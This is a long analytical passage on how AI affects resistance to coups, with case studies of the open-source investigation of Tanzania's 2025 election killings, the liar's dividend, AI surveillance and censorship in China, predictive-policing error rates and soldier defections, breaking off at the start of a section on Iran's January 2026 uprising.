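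A model that no one has tampered with may still be politically unreliable. Alibaba has to follow China's rules on political content, so its models may avoid questions about protest and military rule or slant their answers. This matters more for advice on how people have resisted past coups than for translation. Google trains Gemma to avoid dangerous content, so Gemma may also refuse some harmless requests. If organizers keep a second model in reserve, it should come from a different country than the first.

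If people use the model sparingly, a laptop can produce a useful amount of text on one battery charge. A 70-watt-hour battery lasts two hours if the laptop draws 35 watts while the model writes. At 20 tokens a second, that is 144,000 tokens, enough for more than 500 alerts of 200 words. Long reasoning would drain the battery much sooner, and people may need the laptop for other work.

Devices that stay offline also miss security updates. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, turned published fixes for Firefox into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 per attack, before users received the fixes. Consolidators can download such models too, so a laptop that reconnects after a week-long internet shutdown should be updated before anyone uses it to browse.

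Running a model locally keeps a plan off a company's servers but may leave a full record of it on the laptop. Willison could turn a whole session into a readable document because his program had saved it to a folder, and police who unlocked an organizer's laptop could do the same. Organizers can encrypt the disk, shut the laptop down when it is not in use, delete old sessions and keep members' names out of what they type. The person who looks after the laptop should preferably not also keep the membership list.

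## Documenting abuses and having the record believed

When soldiers or police attack a crowd, people in it often record the attack on their phones. The recordings may influence other soldiers, foreign governments or a court, but only if these audiences believe them, and the authorities can easily deny everything. Opponents therefore need open-source investigation, which establishes facts from public material such as videos, satellite images and social media posts.

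Tanzania's election of 29 October 2025 led to some of the most detailed recent work of this kind. President Samia Suluhu Hassan won with about 98 per cent of the vote after the authorities had kept the main opposition candidates off the ballot. When young people protested, police and armed men in plain clothes shot at them, and the government cut the internet. This was a disputed election rather than a coup, but the investigators' task was much the same as it would be after a coup, because the government they were investigating controlled the police, internet access and the official inquiry.

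### From a video to a finding

The Centre for Information Resilience, which specializes in open-source investigation, explains each step of its work in *Post-Election Violence in Tanzania* (2025). Its investigators began by searching social media in Swahili and English for protest slogans and hashtags, and collected 185 items.

They archived and numbered each item, because a post can disappear at any time. At this stage investigators normally also calculate the file's hash, the same kind of short code that organizers can use to check a downloaded AI model. If the hash still matches years later, nobody has altered the file since the investigators collected it, though somebody could have altered it before then.

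Hashes also reveal exact duplicates, but platforms compress videos, so two copies of the same video often have different hashes. Software or a person then has to compare the images. CIR linked items that showed the same incident, which prevents a killing filmed by three people from being counted as three.

Investigators find where a video was filmed by comparing the buildings, signs and road layouts in it with satellite and street-level images. CIR placed five clips at four points along 372 metres of Morogoro Road, a highway in Dar es Salaam, Tanzania's largest city. It established the exact location of only 44 of the 185 items, or 24 per cent.

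Once investigators have the location, they can work out the time of day from the direction and length of shadows. CIR used this method to conclude that a video of two bodies beside a church was filmed between noon and 1 p.m. The method fails at night and under cloud. The date is harder to establish, because many people uploaded their videos days after filming them. Where CIR could not confirm a date from local reporting, it recorded the uploader's stated date only as a claim.

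Corroboration means finding evidence that does not depend on the first video. A second video of the same two bodies, filmed from a nearby high-rise, helped confirm what the first one showed. In Arusha, a northern city, police shot a pregnant woman as she ran away. *‘Oh my God, this is our Tanzania’*, a CNN report by Mezzofiore, Madowo and Davey-Attlee, describes how the reporters obtained the original file of a video of the shooting, checked its metadata (the information a phone saves with a recording) and interviewed a witness.

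Rob Maher, an expert in forensic audio, worked out how far away the gun was. A rifle bullet travels faster than sound, so a phone near its path records the crack of its shock wave before the boom of the gun. If the bullet averages 690 metres a second and sound travels at 345, the bullet takes 0.16 seconds to cover 112 metres and the boom takes 0.32. A gap of 0.16 seconds therefore means the gun was 112 metres away. Maher found this distance, which matched the position of the police in the footage.

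Courts are stricter about evidence than newspaper readers, and may want to know who obtained a file, from whom, and who could have altered it since. To keep its evidence usable in court, CIR followed guidelines from the International Criminal Court and Eurojust, the European Union's agency for cooperation between prosecutors. It also reported what it could not confirm, including the location of two videos of young men shot at night, allegedly in the city of Mwanza.

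### Where AI saves time

AI can shorten most of these steps, but a person still has to check the results that matter.

| Step | What AI can do | What people still have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Look for slogans in many languages and pick out clips showing weapons or injuries | Ask for footage that nobody has posted |
| Removing duplicates | Match cropped or compressed copies | Decide whether two similar clips show one event |
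| Transcription and translation | Turn hours of speech into searchable text | Check names, dialect and anything that sounds like an order |
| Finding the place | Suggest streets from signs and buildings | Compare each landmark with a satellite image |
| Matching faces and objects | Look for the same person, vehicle or weapon in other clips | Rule out lookalikes |
| Corroboration | Sort statements and point out contradictions | Find witnesses, earn their trust and obtain original files |

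CIR recognized a gunman in two videos by his black T-shirt and the white tape on his rifle's magazines. A model could search hundreds of clips for the same combination much faster than a person. But black T-shirts are common, so the model could match the wrong person, and a false accusation of murder would harm that person and discredit the rest of the work.

Even with a good detector of fakes, investigators still have a lot to check. Microsoft estimates that its own detector is right 95 per cent of the time under good conditions. If 10 of 200 clips were fake, a detector that accurate would flag, on average, 9.5 fakes and 9.5 genuine clips, so half of its warnings would be wrong. Investigators who discarded every flagged clip could lose real evidence of a killing.

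Translations also need checking. Investigators in Tanzania, for example, would want a Swahili speaker to listen to any recording in which an officer seems to give an order to shoot.

The publication dates of the Tanzanian investigations show the most time AI could have saved. The investigations do not report how long each step took, so they cannot show how much of that time AI would have saved.

### Tanzania, from the first videos to the official response

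BBC's *How Tanzania police crushed election protests with lethal force* reports that the government suppressed footage for almost a week by imposing a near-total blackout and threatening to jail anyone who shared it. Dozens of videos appeared after the blackout ended on 4 November. On 21 November, The Star (2025) reported CNN's findings, and CIR published its own on 4 December. In January, DW's *Tanzania* (2026) presented evidence from Mwanza, including a leaked police report that listed 68 dead civilians.

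| Date | Days after the election | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 29 October 2025 | 0 | Protests begin, the first videos reach X, and the government cuts the internet |
| 31 October | 2 | The UN human rights office reports at least 10 deaths |
| 3 November | 5 | Hassan takes the oath of office |
| 4 November | 6 | The block ends and dozens of videos appear |
| By 17 November | 19 | The BBC publishes verified footage |
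| 21 November | 23 | CNN's findings appear, and the government replies that it is reviewing them |
| 23 November | 25 | The government calls CNN's report biased |
| 4 December | 36 | CIR publishes its report |
| 13 January 2026 | 76 | DW publishes its findings on Mwanza |
| 23 April 2026 | 176 | The government's commission of inquiry reports 518 deaths |

CNN published its findings 23 days after the election and 17 days after the blackout ended. If AI had made those 17 days of work ten times as fast, CNN would have published 7.7 days after the election, in about a third of the total time. Hassan would still have been sworn in before then, because the blackout alone lasted six days.

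Four of the five clips from Morogoro Road did reach X on the first day, 29 October. They show a singing crowd, a police truck and people blocking the road. Gunshots are audible in one clip, but none shows a death. Investigators who started immediately and had the best tools could have used these clips to establish that someone fired near protesters, but not that police killed anyone.

Denial took much less time. Officials at first denied that anyone had killed protesters. The health ministry also denied the authenticity of a video showing bodies covering the floor of a Dar es Salaam hospital's morgue, although a woman told CNN she recognized her brother among them. The government's spokesman replied to CNN's findings the day they were published, The Standard reported, and dismissed them two days later. AI can hardly speed up the writing of a one-sentence denial, but it can make the denial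 easier to believe because convincing fakes exist.

Hassan acknowledged some deaths about a week before CNN's report and opened an inquiry the day before it. Videos had been circulating for days by then and may have made outright denial harder. Bereaved families, hospitals and foreign diplomats were also pressing the government, so the timing alone doesn't show how much influence the videos had.

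### An official inquiry with its own evidence

The commission gathered far more material than the outside investigators did. According to Mail & Guardian's *Tanzania inquiry finds 2025 election unrest was organised and financed* (2026), it received 880 video clips and 450 still images. It concluded that trained organizers had planned the violence and paid people to take part. MyJoyOnline reports that the commission's chairman, the retired chief justice Mohamed Chande Othman, did not say who was responsible for the deaths. The opposition called the report a cover-up.

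A commissioner said experts had found that some images were genuine, some came from Kenya and Gaza, and some had been altered with AI to add people or change the background (*The Citizen's Inquiry commission addresses Tanzania's election fatalities and viral images debate*). Fakes do seem to have circulated, since Africa Check found signs that AI had generated a viral video of police officers protesting against Hassan. Whoever made the video may have hoped to encourage defections, but any fake that supports the opposition also gives the government a reason to doubt genuine footage.

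The commission had not published its full report as of May 2026 (Human Rights Watch, 2026), so outsiders could not check which images it had rejected or why. Even the causes of death are unclear. MyJoyOnline reports that 197 of the 518 dead (38 per cent) had been shot, while the Mail & Guardian reports that gunshots caused most of the deaths. The Chanzo's *Tanzania Inquiry Blames Planned Attacks for Election Violence* (2026) reports that examinations of 260 bodies found many deaths from sharp objects or fractures.

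The commission and CNN also disagree about a possible mass grave at Kondo cemetery, north of Dar es Salaam. CNN used satellite images to show that somebody had dug there between 2 and 5 November, but said the exact reason for the digging was unclear. Two human rights groups and witnesses said protesters' bodies were buried there. The commission visited the site, consulted its own satellite experts, and concluded that it was an ordinary cemetery, partly used for seasonal farming, according to The Citizen's *Commission dismisses mass grave claims in Kondo, Kunduchi* (2026). Because satellite images can show disturbed soil but not what lies under it, better image analysis probably could not settle the question, though an independent exhumation could.

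### The liar's dividend

The law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for the benefit a wrongdoer gets from dismissing real evidence as fake. They argued in a 2019 article that calling a real recording fake becomes more plausible as the public better understands how easy recordings are to fake.

Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, tested this in five online experiments with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Each participant learned of a real scandal in which one of four former politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans, had said something offensive or embarrassing. Most read about it, but 3,467 watched a video. In four of the experiments, some participants then read a statement that the researchers had written for the politician, falsely claiming that the story was fake. The statement either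 stressed that nobody can know what is true any more or blamed political opponents. Other participants saw no response.

When the scandal was reported in text, the politician's false claim about uncertainty raised support by 0.17 standard deviations (a measure of how much people's answers vary), and falsely blaming opponents raised it by 0.21. In the first experiment, the share of participants who said they would not support the politician fell from 44 per cent to between 32 and 34 per cent. The claims raised support even among supporters of the other party.

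When the scandal came as video, lying produced no significant gain in support in three of the four tests. In the fourth, held just after the 2022 congressional elections, blaming opponents raised support by 0.14 standard deviations. Participants in that experiment were also more familiar with deepfakes than those in the first one, so the researchers could not tell whether the election, this familiarity or something else explained the difference.

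These results imply that an internet shutdown is more useful to consolidators. People outside the country first hear of a killing through phone calls and written reports, which are easier to dismiss than video, and by the time the video arrives they may have accepted the denial. A quick fact-check can help, however, because Schiff and colleagues found in a further experiment that fact-checking can eliminate the liar's gain.

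A newer experiment suggests that video may no longer offer as much protection. In *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026) showed 182 people in Germany a genuine video of one of two American politicians slurring their words, with an allegation that the politician was drunk. Participants then read either an apology or a claim that the video was a deepfake. Those who read the deepfake claim rated the two politicians' leadership ability at an average of 4.4 and 4.1 on a seven-point scale, compared with about 3 for each after an apology. They were also more inclined to think the video had been manipulated.

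The apology probably explains part of this gap because it confirmed the misconduct, but the size of that part is unknown because the experiment had no group in which the politician stayed silent. Only about a sixth of the gap arose because participants were more likely to believe the video was fake. Most participants were students, and the experiment took place in early 2024, before synthetic video was as convincing as it is today. People who see convincing fakes every week may be readier to accept a claim that a video is fake, much as players of the online voice game became more suspicious of genuine speech.

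The experiments also concern embarrassing behaviour by individual politicians. A government that has shot protesters must explain away bodies, hospital records and grieving families. But it may also control the broadcasters and be able to jail people who contradict it, which no politician in the experiments could do.

Political loyalty may affect whether people believe a recording more than its quality does. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) examines comments on an AI-generated recording, posted in March 2024, in which Sudan's army chief seemed to order an attack on civilians. Only 10.3 per cent of the comments raised the possibility that the recording was AI-generated. Most people who distrusted the post did so because it conflicted with their politics, and some believed the recording but rejected the accompanying story. If people judge real footage in the same way, even excellent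 forensic work will persuade few committed supporters of a new regime, though it would have more effect on officers and officials who have not yet chosen a side.

### Who needs proof, and how soon

Footage can help within minutes when viewers believe it without an investigation. In Myanmar, for example, the people who came out to stop night raids were watching livestreams from streets they knew. An investigator abroad would have needed much longer to verify the same video, and by then the police would have left with their prisoner.

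For soldiers, the best footage probably comes from someone they already trust, such as a relative or a former comrade who was there. If Myanmar's army did cut the internet partly to keep its own soldiers uninformed, its commanders probably thought news of the protests could weaken obedience. There is no comparable evidence from Tanzania, where none of the investigations measured how footage affected soldiers or police. Early on, footage may also matter to senior officials who have not yet chosen a side.

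Foreign governments can wait longer, but they can also act on rougher evidence. On 31 October, while Tanzania was still offline, the UN human rights office reported at least 10 deaths. The same day a diplomatic source said there was credible evidence of at least 500 deaths, close to the figure of 518 that the commission published almost six months later. The match does not prove the early estimate right, because the commission said its figure might be too low, but it does show that diplomats with local contacts can be faster than people analysing videos.

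Verified footage gave foreign politicians evidence they could cite publicly. Four days after CNN's findings appeared, the US Senate Foreign Relations Committee cited them in demanding an independent investigation. The demand came 27 days after the election. That was early enough to influence aid or sanctions but too late to affect the street protests, which had begun to subside by 4 November.

Justice has been much slower. A second commission, under Shaban Lila, is looking for those who planned, incited, financed or carried out the violence, according to allAfrica's *Tanzania* (2026). It began identifying suspects in October 2026. Human Rights Watch's *No Accountability One Year After Tanzania Election Violence* (2026) reports that the authorities had still not arrested anyone for human rights violations committed before or during the vote. A faster investigation would not have changed this,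 because the government decides whether to prosecute. A foreign court or a later Tanzanian government could still use the archived footage if investigators preserve it well enough.

### Protecting the people who film

Investigators can endanger a witness by showing exactly where the witness stood. CIR located a video, filmed from inside a house, of gunmen firing in a residential street. It offered the coordinates only on request, because publishing them might have identified whoever filmed it. Withholding the coordinates protects the witness, but fewer people can check the finding, which makes it easier for the government to dismiss.

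Many Tanzanians sent footage to well-known activists, who could publish it at less risk, instead of posting it themselves. Some files lost their metadata, which made it harder for CIR to establish when they were filmed. The activists also chose what to publish, and may have passed over less dramatic clips that would have helped investigators understand how the police operated.

The most obvious danger of publishing footage is that police can use the faces in it to search for people, and face-recognition software makes the search faster. Some protesters on Morogoro Road wore medical masks, bandanas or motorcycle helmets. Blurring the faces of the others is a sensible precaution, but clothes and voices can also identify people. CIR recognized a gunman by his T-shirt, and police could recognize a witness the same way.

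Blurring changes the file, which gives a government another chance to call it fake. Investigators can reduce this problem by publishing the original's hash alongside the blurred copy. If they later give the original to a court, a matching hash shows that the file hasn't changed since they published the hash.

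## Finding and stopping organizers: what AI adds to the new rulers' speed

In the first days after a seizure of power, the new rulers have to locate opposition leaders, identify their contacts, block or bury their messages, and send police to the right places. Police can also search footage of a protest for the people who took part. AI can speed up each of these tasks, but how much depends on the cameras, records and trained staff the new rulers already control.

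### Locating people the police already know

People seizing power can draw up their first list of names without AI. In Seoul, the defence minister wanted military intelligence to find 14 people. Finding people who have left home takes longer.

China's police have the most extensive tools for finding and stopping organizers. Weber (2025), in *China's AI-Powered Surveillance State*, counts 700 million cameras, one for every two citizens. He writes that language models can enable police to search hundreds of thousands of them in real time for a person in a green hoodie, for example. An officer would need almost ten weeks without a break to watch one minute of footage from each of 100,000 cameras.

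These tools took decades to build, so generals who seize a country with few cameras and scattered records can't put them in place within days. China began to digitize its ministries, including the police, 25 years ago, and has spent the past 15 years trying to connect its databases. Even within one city, police software often doesn't work with other departments' systems.

*The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) reports that Moscow's subway surveillance system identified the activist Nikolay Glukhin after he demonstrated alone in 2019. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in his favour in 2023, but a ruling that slow would come far too late to help people resist a seizure of power.

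Officials can also turn a system built for another purpose against people they have already identified. During a banking scandal in China's Henan province in 2022, local officials reportedly stopped depositors from travelling to a protest by switching their covid health codes to red. They did not have to predict who might protest, because the banks had lists of customers.

### Mapping their contacts

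After police arrest an organizer, they want to know who that person was working with. Phone records can lead them to far too many people. If the organizer has 50 contacts and each of those has 50 more, up to 2,500 people are two steps away, and most of them probably have nothing to do with the resistance.

Police can narrow their search for organizers by reading the messages on an unlocked phone. An officer who spends five seconds on each of 10,000 messages needs almost 14 hours to read them all. If a language model can pick out every mention of a meeting in ten minutes, it is about 83 times as fast. But police first have to seize the phone and unlock it.

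The police also benefit if the government has already merged its records. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares six AI systems, including a policing platform in China, a face-recognition system in Russia and licence-plate readers in the United States. It finds that such systems enable authoritarian practices partly by gathering administrative data and making it available for law enforcement and political punishment. Systems in democracies had features of this kind too, so people who seize power in a democracy may be able to use systems that already exist.

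### Blocking messages and burying them

In September 2025, microphones at a military parade caught Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin discussing organ transplants and immortality. *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (Law, 2026) describes a user of the Chinese app WeChat who joked about it in a private message to a colleague. The message appeared on the user's computer but vanished from their phone, and the colleague never received it. On Chinese platforms, AI scans messages first and people decide the ambiguous cases. This is much faster than having people read everything, and it can stop a message before anyone sees it.

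Filtering works only where the authorities control a platform, server or other place that a great deal of information passes through, which *Censorship Chokepoints* (2025) calls a chokepoint. China's government can give orders to WeChat, but Myanmar's army couldn't give orders to Facebook, so it blocked the whole site, which drove people to VPNs.

Even fast censorship may come after a crowd has formed. In August 2025, residents of Jiangyou, a city in Sichuan, protested over the official response to a bullying case. China Media Project reports that censors rapidly removed videos and comments, and that by 5 August the social network Weibo was blocking searches about the incident. Police still had to break up the protest with truncheons.

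If the new rulers can't filter a platform, they can flood it with false or hostile messages. Suppose people post 200 genuine messages an hour under a protest hashtag and the rulers add 1,800 of their own. Someone who reads 50 messages will see about five genuine ones, and may miss the one that gives the meeting place.

After Myanmar's coup, AI-driven bots harassed activists and filled social media with messages supporting the army, according to *How Autocrats Weaponize AI* (Cevallos, 2025). Protests still grew for weeks, though nobody has measured how many people the bots kept at home. Language models have since made it much easier to write varied messages and to tailor threats to individual activists.

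Molly Roberts and Jennifer Pan, leading scholars of Chinese censorship, discuss these changes in an interview with Truex in *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?* Pan thinks the cost of producing information is falling to zero but people's attention is still limited, so anyone who floods a platform still has to get people to read the posts. Roberts expects AI to make good information harder to find, and wonders whether people will learn to discount what AI produces. Flooding should do the most harm on an open hashtag on the first night, when strangers are looking for instructions. It can do little harm to a closed group whose members know one another, unless a member lets the bots in.

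### Sending police to the right place

Weber writes that AI can suggest where and when to send patrols and how many officers an incident needs. This helps a police force that already has a command centre, live video and staff who can use them. Chinese police robots can identify suspicious behaviour but are not allowed to arrest anyone. The police describe such machines as "digital assistants, not digital deciders". Officers still have to travel to the scene and be willing to act.

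Good surveillance did not stop two large gatherings in China. In November 2022, thousands of people in several cities protested against covid lockdowns, many holding blank sheets of paper. In 2024, tens of thousands of students began cycling 65 kilometres by night from Zhengzhou to Kaifeng. According to Weber, the rides still shocked authorities who had watched them with drones and cameras for weeks. The cyclists were looking for breakfast dumplings and carried national flags, so the authorities could use the cameras to see how many there were but not whether they were a threat.

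### Why it is hard to find unknown opponents

Searching for people who have not yet done anything is much harder than finding a known person. A predictive system gives each person a risk score, and somebody has to decide how high a score must be before the police act. With a low threshold the police arrest many innocent people, and with a high one they miss real opponents. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this problem the autocrat's calibration dilemma.

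If a city of a million people contains ten real threats to the regime, a system that correctly classifies 99 per cent of both threats and non-threats will flag 9.9 of the ten on average. It will also flag 1 per cent of the other 999,990 people, or about 10,000, so only about one flag in a thousand will be correct.

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but misses more real opponents. If a stricter setting flags only 0.1 per cent of innocent people but catches only six of the ten real opponents, the police have about 1,000 innocent people on their list instead of 10,000, and four opponents remain free.

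Checking the flags by hand may take longer than the consolidators have. If analysts spend 15 minutes on each of the 10,000 flags in the first example, a team of 50 needs 50 hours. Sharp and Jenkins estimate that successful coups take at most 48 hours.

Once there is an uprising, a much larger share of the same system's flags are correct, because protesters are more common among the people it checks. If 10,000 of the million people are protesting, the system flags 9,900 of them and 1 per cent of the other 990,000, which is also 9,900, so half the flags are correct. If police run it only on 20,000 people whose phones were near the protest, and half of those people took part, it flags 9,900 protesters and 100 others, so 99 per cent of the flags are correct.

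Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that no amount of processing power can change this arithmetic. That is true if the error rate is fixed, but a better system could make fewer errors. If it were right about 99.999 per cent of people, it would flag the ten threats and only about ten others. The stronger reason to doubt prediction is that the necessary information may not exist, because no camera can record a decision that somebody has not yet made. In Granovetter's model of crowds, a person who will protest once 60 others do may behave exactly like a loyal citizen until those 60 are in the street.

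### Face recognition and unrest in China

The best evidence that surveillance AI reduces unrest comes from *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), which combines 9,267 reports of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020 with records of nearly three million government purchases. In the quarter after unrest, local police bought more face-recognition AI and more high-resolution cameras.

Places with more unrest buy more AI, so a simple comparison could make AI appear to cause unrest. To avoid this problem, Beraja and colleagues used local weather, such as rain and thunder, which affects whether unrest breaks out in a given prefecture (a district below a province) when there is unrest elsewhere in China. They tested whether weather that favours unrest had less effect where the police had already bought a lot of AI.

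Where the police had accumulated one standard deviation more AI, the effect of such weather on unrest was a quarter smaller. An equivalent increase in AI and cameras together cut the effect in half, while cameras alone did not suppress unrest. AI bought by bodies such as hospitals and schools made no clear difference either, which suggests the result does not simply reflect richer or better-run local governments.

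These figures cover only the part of the unrest that depended on the weather, so they do not mean that AI prevented a quarter of all unrest. The result for AI without cameras is only marginally significant in two of the four versions of the analysis. Protests made up about a quarter of the recorded events and the rest were demands and threats, but the pattern was similar for all three.

The time needed to set up such a system matters most for a coup. The police bought the equipment over years, and a single order took about three months to go through. A year after buying AI, they were hiring fewer officers, and more of the new recruits had desk jobs. New rulers could use the system on the first day if they inherited it with its staff, but they could not build one before the consolidation period ended. The data also stop before the 2022 protests, when people in many cities protested at once.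 The equipment may work better against local unrest than against a national uprising.

### Censors that learn from censored speech

Repression can also weaken the AI that rulers use for censorship. A model learns to recognize forbidden speech from examples, and frightened people write few of them. The political scientist Eddie Yang calls this the authoritarian data problem in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*.

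Farrell (2023), in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be*, describes how Yang scored 10 million Weibo posts with a model that a Chinese social media company used to measure political sensitivity. AI censorship became less accurate as repression increased. According to the abstract of an earlier version of Yang's paper, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?*, the drop was larger during crises, when people reveal what they really think. Training on more censored posts made almost no difference, but adding posts by Chinese speakers on Twitter improved accuracy significantly. Farrell gives no figures for these changes.

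The finding builds on *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias*, in which Yang and Roberts (2021) trained language software on Baidu Baike, a censored Chinese encyclopedia, and on the uncensored Chinese Wikipedia. The two versions of the software associated very different adjectives with ideas such as democracy and collective action. According to Yang (2024), in *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI*, Baidu Baike has more than 27 million entries and Chinese Wikipedia about 1.3 million, so a model trained on both learns mostly from the censored one.

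Yang and Roberts (2023) warn in *The Authoritarian Data Problem* that governments can partly solve the problem by collecting posts from freer countries. Law expects this to help less than it might, because people in China use puns and coded phrases that rarely appear on foreign platforms. He advises Chinese dissidents abroad to write plainly so that censors cannot learn the codes from them.

People who seize power in a democracy would have less of a data problem, because citizens have been criticizing politicians openly for years. Current language models also need fewer examples than older software, because they can follow a written instruction such as "remove any message that proposes a gathering." Both points make Yang's finding less reassuring for the first days of a coup than for a long dictatorship. But new symbols would still cause trouble, since no list of banned words would have included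 something like a blank sheet of paper.

### When errors do not hold the rulers back

Surveillance can frighten people even if it often fails. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this the panopticon bluff, after a prison design in which inmates never know whether a guard is watching. They argue that the bluff collapses once people see the system make mistakes, and that until then it hides public anger from the rulers. That may be true over years, but the new rulers need the bluff to last only a few days, and it can work on the first night because nobody has had time to find out whether they can operate the cameras.

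Consolidators in a hurry may also be willing to arrest the wrong people. The calibration dilemma assumes that false arrests cause a damaging backlash, but the backlash might come too late to matter. A shortage of officers would limit them sooner. Suppose each arrest takes four officers two hours, and each officer works 12 hours a day. Arresting 10,000 people in two days would then take about 3,300 officers, mostly to detain people who had done nothing, while arresting 200 known organizers would take 67. Mass arrests could therefore leave too few officers to guard a parliament or a bridge.

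People may eventually get used to indiscriminate control. Zirui Yang's *Censoring the Small Stuff* proposes that when a government censors harmless material as well as political threats, censorship comes to seem normal instead of provoking a backlash. If so, errors might even help the rulers, though this takes time, and people are unlikely to get used to a relative's arrest as easily as to deleted posts.

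Rulers can also fall back on indiscriminate force. In Iran, street cameras did not stop millions of people from protesting in January 2026. Anastasopoulos and Lian attribute the regime's survival to live ammunition and foreign militias, with a death toll that may have exceeded 30,000.

Opponents can adapt by wearing masks, using coded language or leaving their phones at home. During Hong Kong's 2019 protests, they shone lasers at cameras and hid behind umbrellas, though Cevallos cites reports that police still arrested some people with the help of AI. Surveillance can also slow organizers without identifying anyone, if they give up their fastest tools to avoid it. People who leave their phones at home can't receive a change of plan or livestream a raid, and coded language that confuses a filter may also confuse a stranger who wants to join.

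### Hours, weeks and months

The table gives a judgement of how much AI adds to each task over time. It assumes that the consolidators keep the state's existing systems and staff, and that the network is on.

| Task | First hours | First weeks | Later months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locating known leaders | Large if cameras and records are already connected, otherwise small | Large | Large, except for leaders who have gone abroad |
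| Mapping contacts | Small until police seize and unlock phones | Large | Large |
| Filtering messages | Large on platforms the state already controls, otherwise almost none | Moderate, as the rulers put pressure on companies | Large, though people keep inventing new codes |
| Flooding discussion | Moderate on open channels, small in closed groups | Moderate | Smaller if people learn to ignore it |
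| Directing police | Moderate where a command centre already exists | Moderate | Large, as police buy equipment and train staff |
| Predicting who will resist | Almost none | Small | Small, apart from the fear it causes |

Police will often identify members of the first crowd only days later, after going through the footage. In China, the authorities detained or pressured some of the 2022 protesters after lifting the lockdown rules that had brought them out. The prospect of being identified later can keep people at home on the first night, because they have to consider who will have the recordings next week. If the takeover fails, the new rulers will lose control of the police and the cameras, and the footage may become evidence against them. The threat of later identification is therefore strongest when people already expect the takeover to succeed.

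## Winning refusals from security forces, and whether they are still needed

Cameras and software can help police find an organizer, but officers still have to make the arrest. Mass resistance usually works by making soldiers, police, officials and workers less willing to carry out the rulers' orders, until too few of them do. It seldom works by overpowering the officers.

A crowd gives a soldier more reason to disobey. Shooting is harder when the people are unarmed and might include relatives. A large crowd also makes the rulers more likely to fall, and a soldier who has fired on it may then face trial. Civilians can refuse too. Chenoweth's examples in Dawson College's *Changing sides doesn't always make for transformation* (2017) include transport workers during the Californian farm workers' movement as well as security forces in the Philippines.

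### How much defection helps

The best-known evidence comes from Chenoweth and Stephan's *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2008), which covers 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 to overthrow a government or liberate a territory. Major nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53 per cent of the time, compared with 26 per cent for violent ones. Chenoweth and Stephan argue that nonviolent campaigns attract more people and are more likely to prompt defections, while an armed campaign gives the government an excuse to hit back.

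Chenoweth later wrote that defections by security forces dramatically increase a nonviolent campaign's chances of success. *Standing Idly by during the Revolution* (Gates, Dahl and Nygård, 2016) agrees, and finds that widespread defection ends such campaigns relatively quickly. But brutal repression can also end them quickly.

These figures are weak evidence about the first night of a coup. Most of the campaigns opposed established rulers or foreign occupiers, and a protest that soldiers crushed on its first day may never have grown large enough to count as a major campaign. Defection is also a result of success as well as a cause, because some soldiers defect when the rulers are already losing.

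*Disaggregating Defection* describes the evidence that nonviolent campaigns cause defections as limited and mixed, partly because researchers have lumped different kinds of disloyalty together. A soldier weighs the downsides of repressing people, of fighting and of leaving, and these may favour one kind of disloyalty over another. The study finds that nonviolent campaigns make large-scale shifts of loyalty more likely, but affect only some kinds of disloyalty.

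One cross-national study, summarized by Peace Science Digest, counts a defection only when part of the security forces changes sides and openly supports the opposition. By that definition, the soldiers in Seoul would not count, because they held back without joining anyone. Gates and colleagues do count shirking, which was enough in Seoul.

Winning over an army can also be dangerous. Egypt's generals abandoned Mubarak in 2011, and two years later they overthrew his elected successor. Chenoweth warns that the political system does not always change when an army switches sides.

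### Asking soldiers to refuse, and stopping them

The political scientist Laura Gamboa argues in the Journal of Democracy (2026) that opponents can bring about defections by making it harder to stand with an autocrat and easier to leave. These two aims can conflict. A threat to prosecute every soldier makes staying loyal riskier, but it gives soldiers who have already obeyed one bad order a reason to keep fighting. A better offer is specific, such as a promise that nobody who stays in barracks tonight will face charges, and it has to come from someone who could keep that promise.

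AI can write such appeals quickly. Suppose 200 volunteers want to send a personal message to each of 20,000 soldiers. At ten minutes a message, the job takes them almost 17 hours. If a model drafts the messages and a volunteer spends 30 seconds checking each, it takes 50 minutes, which is 20 times as fast. A model could also write each appeal in the soldier's first language and explain which orders are unlawful.

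Volunteers can still reach soldiers only if they have the soldiers' numbers and the soldiers have their phones. Since soldiers probably trust relatives more than strangers, opponents might do better to use AI to find which of their own members have relatives in a particular unit, and have those members call. True news that other units have refused orders is probably the most useful thing a caller can pass on, because it changes what the soldier expects everyone else to do.

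Commanders can respond by collecting phones, confining soldiers to their bases or using troops from another region. They can also send fake appeals in the opponents' name, which AI makes as quick to write as real ones, and arrest whoever answers. Some rulers hire foreigners. The political scientist Seva Gunitsky recalls in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* (2026) that Abu Dhabi's crown prince paid half a billion dollars in 2011 for a foreign battalion to put down internal revolts.

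AI could also help rulers watch their own subordinates. Gunitsky, who developed the argument with Bruce Schneier, gives the example of software that flags a change in an official's spending or meetings. China's Zero Trust system compared more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement and nepotism. Local governments began to roll it back in 2019 under pressure from the officials it covered. New rulers would struggle to build anything similar in a few days, and they could learn little from past spending about whether a captain would fire on a crowd.

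### Iran, January 2026

Iran's uprising is the strongest recent evidence against the hope that speed and numbers will be enough. It opposed a regime that had been in power since 1979 and had had decades to prepare, unlike officers who have just begun a coup.

On 28 December 2025 merchants in Tehran closed their shops to protest inflation and the falling currency. The UK government's *Country bulletin Iran* (2026) cites a count of 31 protests on 31 December and 70 on 2 January. The protests eventually reached 200 towns and cities in all 31 provinces and were the largest wave since 1979. They peaked on 8 January, when the authorities cut the internet and telephone lines.

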